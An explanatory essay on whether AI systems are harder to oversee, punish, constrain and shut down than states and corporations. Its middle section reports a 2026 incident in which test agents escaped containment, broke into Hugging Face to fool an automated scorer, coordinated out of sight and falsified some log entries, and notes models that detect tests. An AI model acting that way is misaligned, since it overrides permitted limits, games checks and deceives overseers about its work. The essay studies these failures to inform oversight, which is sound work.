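# Whether AI systems are harder to oversee and shut down than other powerful institutions

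## What is being compared, and what it means to control an institution

Government departments, large companies and secret police forces can all do great harm, and much of their work goes on out of public view. Over centuries, societies have developed ways to restrain them, such as audits, courts, fines, dismissals, budgets, constitutions and, as a last resort, laws that abolish an office or dissolve a firm. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, and some researchers expect them to become more capable than any of these institutions. People disagree about whether the same methods will work on AI. Some think AI systems are harder to control than any institution, while others think they are easier to control, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "AI system" and "control".

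### Four things called an AI system

Suppose a city's benefits office uses AI to sort applications for housing support. The model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run. The office rents a service instead of holding the file itself. The service consists of the weights running on a company's servers, together with instructions, filters, user accounts and logs. When an application comes in, the office starts an agent, which is a running copy of the model that takes actions with tools over many steps. The agent opens the application, checks the income against a register, drafts a letter and stops. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and it has directors, staff and a bank account. The office is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use.

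A demand to "shut down the AI" could mean any of four acts here. A clerk could end the agent halfway through the application, which would affect one applicant. The developer could withdraw the service, which would cut off every customer at once. Someone could try to delete the weights, which would work only if they found every copy. Or a court could wind up the company, but the weights might then pass to whoever buys its assets.

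How easily a model can be shut down also depends on who holds its weights. In the example, one company keeps them. Other developers publish theirs and cannot withdraw these open-weight models afterwards. A state can also build a model into its own police or army, and then the body with the power to switch it off also wants to use it.

The institutions being compared with AI differ just as much. A bureaucracy is a hierarchy of officials who apply rules to cases. A corporation is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and can outlive its founders. Its shareholders own it and its board directs it. An authoritarian apparatus is the police, security services, army and party offices through which an unelected ruler governs. A tax office answers to ministers and courts, and a company answers to its owners and regulators, but an authoritarian apparatus answers to little besides the ruler.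 An AI system could therefore be harder to control than the Danish tax authority but easier to control than the East German secret police, so the claim that AI is "harder to control than institutions" is too vague to assess unless the speaker says which institution they mean.

### Four forms of control

| Form of control | What it consists of | With an institution | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
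| Oversight | Finding out what a body or system does and why, during or after the fact | Audits, inspections, leaks, court orders for documents | Logs, tests, study of the weights |
| Sanction | A cost for misconduct, meant to deter it or to answer for it | Fines, dismissal, prison | Disputed: perhaps only a penalty for the developer or deployer |
| Constraint | Anything that stops a body or system from doing something it would otherwise do | Budgets, statutes, subordinates who refuse | Limits on tools, permissions and network access |
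| Shutdown | An end to operation, for a time or for good | Suspension, repeal of the founding law, dissolution | An ended process, a withdrawn service, deleted weights |

Accountability combines several of these. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

A body can be easy to control in one of these ways and hard in another. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had only six members and needed only a majority, as Lewis and Runciman (2023) recounted soon afterwards in *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, and Microsoft, one of the biggest investors, got a minute's notice. The sanction was easy to impose, although it didn't last, as Altman had his job back within a week. Overseeing the company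 was harder, because almost nobody outside the room could say why the board had acted. Any competent outsider can test an open-weight model for months, which no secret service would allow, but nobody can withdraw the model once it has been released.

### The principal and agent problem

Economists trace much of this difficulty to the relationship between a principal and the agent she engages to act for her. ("Agent" here means anyone in that role, not AI agents in particular.) The agent knows more about the work than she does and has aims of his own, so he can serve himself while appearing to serve her. Shareholders have this problem with managers, and voters have it with ministries. A dictator has a dangerous form of it with his guards, who are also the people best placed to remove him.

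A principal usually tries to keep an agent honest by watching him and by changing what he stands to gain or lose. Let *g* be the agent's gain from cheating, *p* the chance that the principal catches him, and *F* the penalty if she does. An agent who cares only about the expected result stays honest when *pF* is greater than *g*. If cheating brings in 1,000 pounds and the principal catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 pounds. She can raise *p* by watching more closely or *F* by punishing harder, and within limits, more of one can make up for less of the other. If the agent does not care about the penalty, no value of *p* will deter him, and she must rely on constraint or shutdown.

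Institutions are partly an answer to the principal-agent problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* gives the standard economic account, in which corporations exist because a hierarchy avoids the cost of endless bargaining between separate parties and lets managers monitor and command. But each layer of the hierarchy is also a new principal with its own agents.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the analysis to AI agents, which are likely to have information that their human principals lack. It also raises questions about loyalty, which the law of agency requires of human agents, and about delegation, since an AI agent may pass work on to other agents, human or artificial. The usual remedies seem unreliable here because rewards may not change how an AI agent pursues its goal, and monitoring may fail when agents act at great speed and scale or in ways no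 supervisor would think to look for. These arguments from law and economics describe what might go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem of controlling AI in two, and *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) restates the division. The first problem is between the sponsors of an AI project and the people they hire to build it, and ordinary management can deal with it. The second is between the project and the system it creates, and requires techniques that don't yet exist. On this account, the second problem arises only with superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, because such a system would find self-preservation and resources useful for almost any goal. *Governing AI Agents* says the second problem starts earlier, with agents that are merely fast, numerous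 and hard to interpret.

### Where the comparison comes from

Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* in 1651 by comparing the state to an automaton, an "artificial man" that is stronger than a natural one and that people build for their own protection. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, begins a history with this image. He treats modern states and corporations as artificial agents because they carry out decisions on a scale no person could manage, and because people can reproduce them from a blueprint in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. He calls the transformation they brought about the First Singularity, after the futurists' term for the moment when AI remakes human life.

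Runciman acknowledges limits to the likeness between states and AI. Hobbes never credited the state with a mind of its own and thought that groups were, if anything, stupider than their members. The state's strength is its reach. Runciman also says that states and corporations have not yet entirely escaped their human make-up, though thinking machines may change that. He told Helen Lewis that if killer robots do finish humanity off, it will be because people lost control of their political and economic machinery. A hostile review in the New Statesman (2023) saw political quietism in his detachment from war and inequality. The worry has some force, since describing states as machines can make it seem that nobody is responsible for their crimes. Runciman sees this risk too, and warns against excusing states and corporations.

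Danzig (2022), a former US Secretary of the Navy, approaches the question as an administrator in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*. He groups markets with bureaucracies and computers because all three use the same method. A form reduces a household to ticked boxes, a market reduces a harvest to a price, and a computer reduces a photograph to numbers. Each system then matches patterns without any account of what causes them, which makes it both powerful and opaque.

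According to Danzig, how much the opacity matters depends on who faces it. A driver can ignore how the gearbox works. Someone who is refused a benefit is angry mainly because the office has misjudged her, and only secondarily because she can't follow its procedure. An officer who decides together with a machine whether to fire needs to know the machine's weaknesses. Overseers need to understand the most, because their job is to find the risks that everyone else has overlooked, but even they will never eliminate the opacity completely.

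Armies and regulators usually test a machine against a specification, approve it and put it into service. Danzig thinks a machine that changes with experience is more like a junior official than a lorry. Organisations train and examine junior officials, then keep watching them through probation, supervision and audit, and later give them wider duties or remove them. He proposes that such machines be reassessed continuously in the same way, and soon, whereas the controls on bureaucracies and markets developed over centuries, often after a disaster. The stock market crash of 1929, for example, led to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

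Danzig's view of AI is dated. He thought the machines of 2022 matched patterns without understanding causes, and that only humans could understand causes. The case for continuous supervision doesn't depend on that claim. The analogy with probation is harder to defend. A junior official on probation wants to keep the job, so probation influences her conduct as well as revealing it. Probation would also reveal a machine's conduct, but it might not influence it.

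*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (Elsner, 2024) takes the state alone as its model. Elsner argues that superintelligence has a precedent, whereas much writing on the subject assumes it has none and that its behaviour must be worked out from first principles. In Elsner's view, the likeliest superintelligence is a system of many cooperating agents, and states already combine many different intelligences to reach superhuman goals. States have principal-agent problems. They also show what AI theorists call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as survival and resources. If the likeness holds, political theory offers remedies in checks and balances and Hannah Arendt's idea of legitimacy, both of which describe how the preferences of a state's members limit what it does. Elsner also warns that computing could reduce the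 number of people who take part in a state's decisions, which would remove part of what restrains it.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligences

Some writers go beyond comparing AI to human collectives and call the collectives themselves superintelligent. The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research, in a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilisation as a superintelligence already aligned with human interests. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, also group AI with markets and bureaucracies, but they see a language model as a means of reorganising relations among people, and so think that talk of a coming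 superior mind misunderstands what AI is.

The sharpest reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It examines which abilities a corporation has beyond those of its members. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because the work divides into thousands of parts. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would have played little better than its best player. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster. AISafety.info, an introductory site, uses Bostrom's terms to argue that corporations come close to collective superintelligence but have neither speed superintelligence nor quality superintelligence. For example, ten thousand average physicists probably would not have discovered general relativity.

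Arbital's other argument, which bears directly on control, is that a corporation consists of people with lives outside it. An executive may pass up a profit for the company for fear of prison, and an employee who commits a crime for the firm takes the risk personally while others collect most of the benefit. The firm also faces rivals, governments and a public of equal or greater intelligence, all moving at human speed. Arbital contrasts this with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Some of the powers Arbital lists for this AI, such as a runaway increase in its own intelligence, remain conjecture, but exact copying and high speed are ordinary properties of software, so the comparison has to account for them.

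Human control of states and corporations is also limited evidence that people could control AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) replies that people control nation states and large companies, imperfectly but mostly to their benefit. But he concedes that they do so by getting one powerful body to act against another, as when the European Union legislates against social media companies. The equivalent for AI would be to set one system against another of similar ability, for instance in a debate before a human judge, and Bowkis doubts that the judge could always tell which system had won.

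### Two rival theses

The case that AI systems are harder to control than institutions rests on three premises.

1. An AI system fears nothing. It has no salary, liberty or reputation to lose, so the threat of a sanction does not deter it.
2. An AI system can copy itself. Its weights can exist in many identical copies, and stopping one leaves the others running.
3. An AI system needs no human cooperation. Institutions act through people who can refuse, stall or leak, and a machine that carries out the work itself removes them.

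The opposite case, that AI systems are easier to control, has three of its own.

4. Overseers can record an AI system. They can log what goes into it and what comes out, and run it again under the same conditions.
5. Developers can edit an AI system. They can retrain it or alter its weights directly, which nobody can do to an official's mind.
6. Its owners can delete an AI system. They need no trial, no severance pay and no act of parliament.

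*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) states premise 3 most fully, pointing out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. It cites states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Belrose and Pope take a position close to premise 5 in "AI is easy to control", arguing that access to the weights allows stronger control techniques than any that work on humans. Bowkis replies that even a small failure rate is serious in a sufficiently capable system.

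All six premises could be true together, because they concern different forms of control. Premise 4 is about oversight, premise 1 is about sanctions, and premises 3 and 5 are mainly about constraint. Premises 2 and 6 conflict directly over shutdown, and which one applies depends on who holds the weights. Who can record and edit a model also depends on this. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can do both, but a regulator can do so only if the developer grants access or the law compels it.

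## Oversight: finding out what an official or a machine has done

Most other forms of control depend on oversight. A minister cannot punish an official for conduct she never hears about, and she has no reason to reform or close an office if she doesn't know it is failing. Governments had to work out how to oversee large organisations long before AI systems existed.

### Patrols and alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways in which the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators and their staff search a sample of an agency's work for violations, through audits, site visits and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they write rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain to the agency, a court or Congress. Congress steps in when somebody complains.

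Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms. Legislators who patrol spend most of their time examining conduct that harms nobody, and can still miss the case that matters. With an alarm, the people affected look for the problems, and legislators get credit for fixing something voters care about.

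Patrols can easily miss rare errors. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year and gets ten of them badly wrong. An auditor who reads 200 files at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding any of the ten, but the people affected probably already know that something is wrong.

Both methods depend on records. Officials write down what they decide so that a colleague can take over the case, and an auditor or a judge can use the same files to reconstruct what happened. Where the files are incomplete or false, overseers depend on insiders, which is why many countries protect employees from dismissal for reporting wrongdoing.

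A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to its inspector general, but it did not uncover his fraud before he confessed.

A secret service defeats most of these methods. The people it watches do not know they are being watched, so they cannot complain. Its files are secret, and an employee who leaks them risks prison. It divides work so that few employees know enough to see the full extent of a wrong. Inspectors with security clearance can visit, but they see mainly what the service shows them and have few outside complaints to check it against. From 1956 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation ran COINTELPRO, a covert programme to disrupt domestic political groups. The public began to learn of such activities in 1971, after burglars broke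 into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers.

An authoritarian state's security service is even harder to oversee, because the ruler is its only overseer and learns about it from the people with the most to hide. Rulers often set up a second service to watch the first.

### The case that AI is easier to oversee

The blogger Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that a computer is about as far from a secret policeman as anything could be, because its owner can watch it all the time and do things to it that would be criminal if done to an employee. His main example is a driverless Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. The car is covered in cameras and has the company's name painted on its side, whereas a human driver who kills a pet often leaves before anyone reads the number plate. Masley roughly estimates that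 human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals per mile as Waymo does, though most of those deaths attract no attention.

The taxi is a favourable case because it has an obvious owner and does its damage in a public street. But the argument also applies to software that nobody can see. The benefits office in the earlier example could keep a copy of every application its AI system received and every letter the system drafted, whereas no office could keep such a record of its clerks' informal conversations.

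An overseer can also repeat a test on a model. She can submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, and restore the model to its original state after each attempt. Researchers who study discrimination by employers do something similar with invented job applications, but they can send only a few to each firm, and the manager who reads them may judge them differently from one week to the next. Overseers can't copy an institution such as the US central bank to test how it would respond to many different banking crises.

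Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model as it works and sometimes identify what a particular part does. Nobody is allowed to examine the brains of an institution's staff in this way, and few people could interpret them. Developers can retrain a model and repeat the same tests to see whether its behaviour has improved, while a minister who wants a department to behave differently has to change its rules, pay or staff and wait for the results.

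An AI model has no legal right to privacy, so nobody needs a warrant to read what it writes. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because anyone who reads all the logs of a benefits system also reads about the applicants' incomes, illnesses and family quarrels.

These advantages depend on who holds the model. A company that serves its own model has all of them. Nobody has all the logs for an open-weight model, because each user runs a private copy. If a security service builds a model into its own work, any logs are as secret as the rest of its files. Suspects are no better able to complain when the model picks them out than when an officer does.

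It is fairer to compare a central bank with an AI system that could set interest rates and do everything else the bank does than with a chatbot, which looks better in the comparison because it has almost no power. Central banks pursue aims such as stable prices mostly within the law, and people outside them can usually follow what they are doing. Nobody knows whether an AI system with the same powers would be as easy to follow.

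### What a model's account of itself is worth

An official who refuses a claim can give her reasons, and so can a model, but a reader who replied to Masley doubted that the two sets of reasons mean the same thing. The reader wrote that a driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed but has some basis in thoughts the driver had, while a model asked to explain a decision might write a plausible story unconnected to the computation that produced it. The reader conceded that bureaucracies are often no better at explaining why they refused a claim.

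The objection is strongest against explanations that a model writes after the event. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This is better evidence because the model uses it to reach the answer, but it is still text that the model produced and may leave things out. Researchers have reported that the written reasoning of some 2026 models is harder to monitor than that of earlier ones. Some models can also detect a test and may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

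### The Hugging Face incident

Figures from an incident in July 2026 help in judging whether overseers can keep up with the volume and speed of AI activity. Agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

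| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of it |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff investigated an internal system that had failed under the agents' activity | Responders found an intrusion, but the leaders of incident response did not know how much the agents were communicating |
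| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | Neither company knew of the connection |
| 19 July | A second security alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
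| 20 July | The companies compared what they had found | Both |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the attack, and the company made it public within days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous agents but could not name the model behind them. OpenAI supplied the answer four days later, almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

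It therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to establish who was responsible, and 23 days from the alert of 27 June. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the patrol failed and the victim raised the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, but the staff who handled the June alert had the important facts. They had found out which test was responsible and that its agents were using an improvised message board, and they judged this harmless.

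### Recorded, but not read

Much of the evidence was already on OpenAI's own machines. The company had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but applied it mainly to the coding agents its staff used and much less to research and testing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring in place did not alert the researchers running the test. Knowing now what to look for, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

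OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had written. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, so anyone reading it at the time would have had little doubt that something was wrong.

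The researchers' main difficulty was reading all the records. They had about 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 of computing credit over six days. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

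Hugging Face had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. It tried commercial models first, but their safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

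A department's archive can also be too large for auditors to read, but it grows only as fast as its clerks can write. Automated reading doesn't eliminate the problem. If a monitor checks 20,000 agents and wrongly flags one in every hundred, its owner has 200 false alarms to investigate, each with a very long transcript. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more real cases. The agents' speed adds to the difficulty, since more than 50 had joined the message board within a few hours of its first message.

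Most of the transcripts also lacked a little of the agent's activity, and in about 7 per cent of them the agents had falsified some entries. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Officials falsify records too, so the incident mainly weakens the assumption that a machine's log is a neutral record, at least when the machine has access to the system that keeps it.

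### Who is allowed to look

The three researchers worked on terms that a state auditor would refuse. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could request data but could not fetch it themselves, and they had no access to the research model responsible for most of the attack. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how good its own investigation was. But they took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report marks. METR had already set out what a fuller inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs had caused the misconduct and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR estimated that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

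A national audit office usually has a legal right to see a department's files without the department's permission. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, but these are powers to investigate a company after something has gone wrong. Rules written for products on sale may also miss a model that is never released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, warns that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the breach.

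Anthropic, a rival developer, has since agreed to give METR staff access close to an employee's, but not access to the designs of its models. Bank supervision is a precedent, since US regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, although the banks have to accept them.

Overseers of AI companies also still depend on human insiders. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, and the executives told them that the tests had to go ahead quickly. The newspaper based its report on emails it had seen and on unnamed employees.

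OpenAI later fired three safety researchers. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the incident. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story that appeared in the Hindustan Times. They say they had pressed for more cooperation on safety across the industry and had warned against new model designs that would be harder to understand. Whistleblowing in ministries and banks leads to similar disputes. Even when logs are complete, outsiders still need insiders to tell them which logs to ask for.

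### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticize laws and standards on AI for confusing oversight with control. They use "control" to mean technical and managerial measures that prevent a failure before or while a system operates, and "oversight" to mean reviewing conduct afterwards or supervising it at the policy level. Oversight can detect a failure, lead to a remedy or give people a reason to do better next time, but it can prevent a failure only if somebody also has a means of control to use once warned.

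Supervision and control do not always go together. An engine's fuel pump works too fast for any person to supervise, but engineers can control it well because they know in advance what it should and should not do. A clerk who approves every recommendation a computer makes may prevent nothing, and Manheim and Homewood warn that such a clerk gives an automated process only the appearance of supervision. Oversight also requires understanding, as Danzig says of both machines and bureaucracies. An audit of the logs helps only if the auditor can work out from them what happened.

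On 27 June OpenAI had a fair amount of oversight but did not use its control. Staff received the alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. On 5 and 6 July they did use their control, taking the damaged system offline and blocking the routes they knew about. But the people in charge did not yet understand how the agents were working together, and within days the agents had found another way to do so.

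OpenAI's new procedure is meant to connect the two. The company now calls out staff at any hour for the most serious alerts and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Doubt is now enough reason to pause a test, while in June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The procedure still depends on someone answering the call, and in August OpenAI had not finished building a way to end a test automatically if nobody did.

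## Punishment: whether a sanction can reach an AI system or only its owner

Once an inquiry has established who did wrong, a government can punish them. The threat of punishment also deters people whom no inspector will ever visit, but it works only on those with enough to lose.

Suppose an official could gain 50 by taking a bribe, and her employer catches one bribe-taker in ten. To deter her, or any other agent, the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *S*, must exceed the gain, *g*. *S* includes the loss of salary, pension and liberty as well as any fine, and here it must be more than 500. If she stands to lose 1,000, her expected loss from taking the bribe is 100, twice what she would gain.

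A firm that owns only 300 and is offered the same gain does better by cheating. A court can order it to pay 1,000, or a million, but can collect no more than 300, so the expected cost never rises above 30. Lawyers call such a firm judgment proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) applies this reasoning to accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so may take too little care. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

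If *L* is the most that an actor can lose, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × min(*S*, *L*) > *g*. Raising the penalty *S* above *L* adds no deterrence, but better detection still helps. The firm with 300 would have reason to behave if the chance of detection rose above one in six. But if an AI system values nothing it could lose, *L* is zero and no penalty can deter it.

Some AI systems fit that description better than others. A model that sorts housing applications has no savings or plans, but an agent that works towards a goal for weeks has something at stake in a limited sense, since it can't reach the goal if it is switched off. The formula also leaves out that people often follow rules out of habit, loyalty or shame. Developers can try to train similar dispositions into a model, but a model that obeys because of its training is not responding to a threat.

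### When the offender is a company or a state

Institutions are also hard to punish effectively. The title of Coffee (1981), *No Soul to Damn*, comes from a remark usually credited to Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, who asked how anyone could expect a corporation to have a conscience when it had no soul to damn and no body to kick. A corporation can be fined, but fines run into what Coffee called the deterrence trap. When detection is unlikely, a fine large enough to deter may be more than the firm can pay. Even a fine it can pay may fall on shareholders and employees who had no part in the offence.

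*No Soul to Damn* argues for punishing both the firm and the manager who made the decision. It also examines an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares. Such a fine draws on the company's future profits as well as its present cash, and it need not lead to redundancies. Coffee (2021) still recommended the idea forty years later, arguing that somebody has to feel the penalty.

A criminal prosecution destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In June 2002 a Houston jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after hiding its debts. The judge fined Andersen $500,000, a trivial sum for a business with revenue of about $9 billion a year. But the conviction meant that Andersen could no longer audit companies listed in the United States, and clients had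 been leaving since prosecutors brought the charge. Most of its roughly 28,000 American employees soon had to find other jobs, though few had ever worked on Enron. In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. The ruling came too late to revive the firm, which had about 200 people left.

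The real penalty was therefore far too large, though the nominal one was far too small. American prosecutors now often choose a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the company pays, promises reforms and avoids conviction if it keeps its promises. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks corporate criminal liability could deter misconduct but today largely fails to. He blames these agreements and the generous sentence reductions for companies whose compliance programmes had failed to prevent the offence. He observes that cash fines now seem mainly to raise share prices, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

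An authoritarian apparatus is harder still to punish while it holds power. East German guards who shot people trying to cross the Berlin Wall could expect a bonus or a medal. After reunification, courts in Berlin tried 246 people over deaths at the border and convicted 132: 80 former guards, 42 senior military officers and 10 members of the party leadership. Most of the guards received suspended sentences. The guard who fired the fatal shot at Chris Gueffroy in February 1989 was first sentenced to three and a half years in prison, but a later court reduced this to a two-year suspended sentence. Egon Krenz, the last communist leader, was sentenced to six and a half years and served about four. German courts probably sent fewer than fifty people to prison for East German state crimes of any kind.

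These trials gave families a public finding that the killings were crimes, but they can have done little to deter the guards. A guard in 1985 could face trial only if his state ceased to exist, which hardly anyone expected. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty of 10,000 is an expected penalty of only 10.

### Correction instead of punishment

Masley sees social punishment as only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one, since many people go on behaving terribly after being punished. A developer can change the machine directly. One reader of his post added that training already does everything accountability is meant to do, and that only someone who wanted revenge for its own sake could want more than that.

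Training uses penalties of a kind. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's weights so that low-scoring behaviour becomes less likely. Unlike a legal threat, which works only if its target anticipates the penalty, this adjustment works whether or not the model anticipates it.

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) sets out the purposes people usually give for punishment. Correction serves some of them well and others hardly at all.

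| Purpose | Punishing a person | Retraining or deleting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Prison keeps the offender from most further crimes | Deletion ends the danger if no copy survives |
| Rehabilitation | Treatment or education may change the offender | Retraining may change every copy the developer runs |
| Deterring the offender | Fear of another penalty | None, though successful retraining makes it unnecessary |
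| Deterring others | Other people see the penalty and hold back | None for other models, but developers may take more care |
| Retribution | The offender gets what the offence deserves | None, unless a model can deserve something |
| Condemnation | A conviction declares the act wrong | Little, if the developer makes the change quietly |

Developers can correct a fault in an AI system only after someone detects it, while a credible threat of punishment also deters people who would never have been caught. This difference matters less for common faults in a widely used model. If each failure has a one in ten chance of being detected, and the chances are independent, overseers have about a 99.5 per cent chance of detecting at least one failure in fifty. The developer can then correct every copy it serves, whereas a department that dismisses one corrupt clerk influences her colleagues only through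 fear.

The arithmetic is much less reassuring when the first failure is a disaster. Retraining also has to work, and a model that can recognise a test may pass it without behaving any differently in ordinary use. Users of an open-weight model can also keep running the uncorrected version.

### When nobody seems to be to blame

Retribution and condemnation require a culprit, and some philosophers think there may be none when a learning machine causes harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias noted that we ordinarily hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it is used, so eventually nobody may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to blame its makers, although it would not be appropriate to blame the machine either.

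The usual objection is that whoever chose to release a machine they could not predict can be held responsible for that choice. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries without proof of fault, even though the keeper cannot predict what the animal will do. The objection works better for compensation than for blame, because a keeper who took every sensible precaution may owe the victim money without deserving prison.

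In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose its own targets, and the commanding officer never ordered an attack on prisoners. Sparrow argued that punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He held that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. Critics reply that an officer who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon accepts responsibility for the risk, much as she does with artillery that may miss. That comparison fits less well as weapons become more independent.

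In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, and that as robots cause more of the harm, they will often find no suitable person. They may then blame a scapegoat, such as the person most closely involved, or lose respect for a legal system that punishes nobody. The main objection is that the retribution gap may be no loss. Anyone who thinks retribution was never a good reason to punish could welcome machines that make it pointless, and Danaher allowed for that response. Victims would still have to accept going without retribution, and nobody knows how many would.

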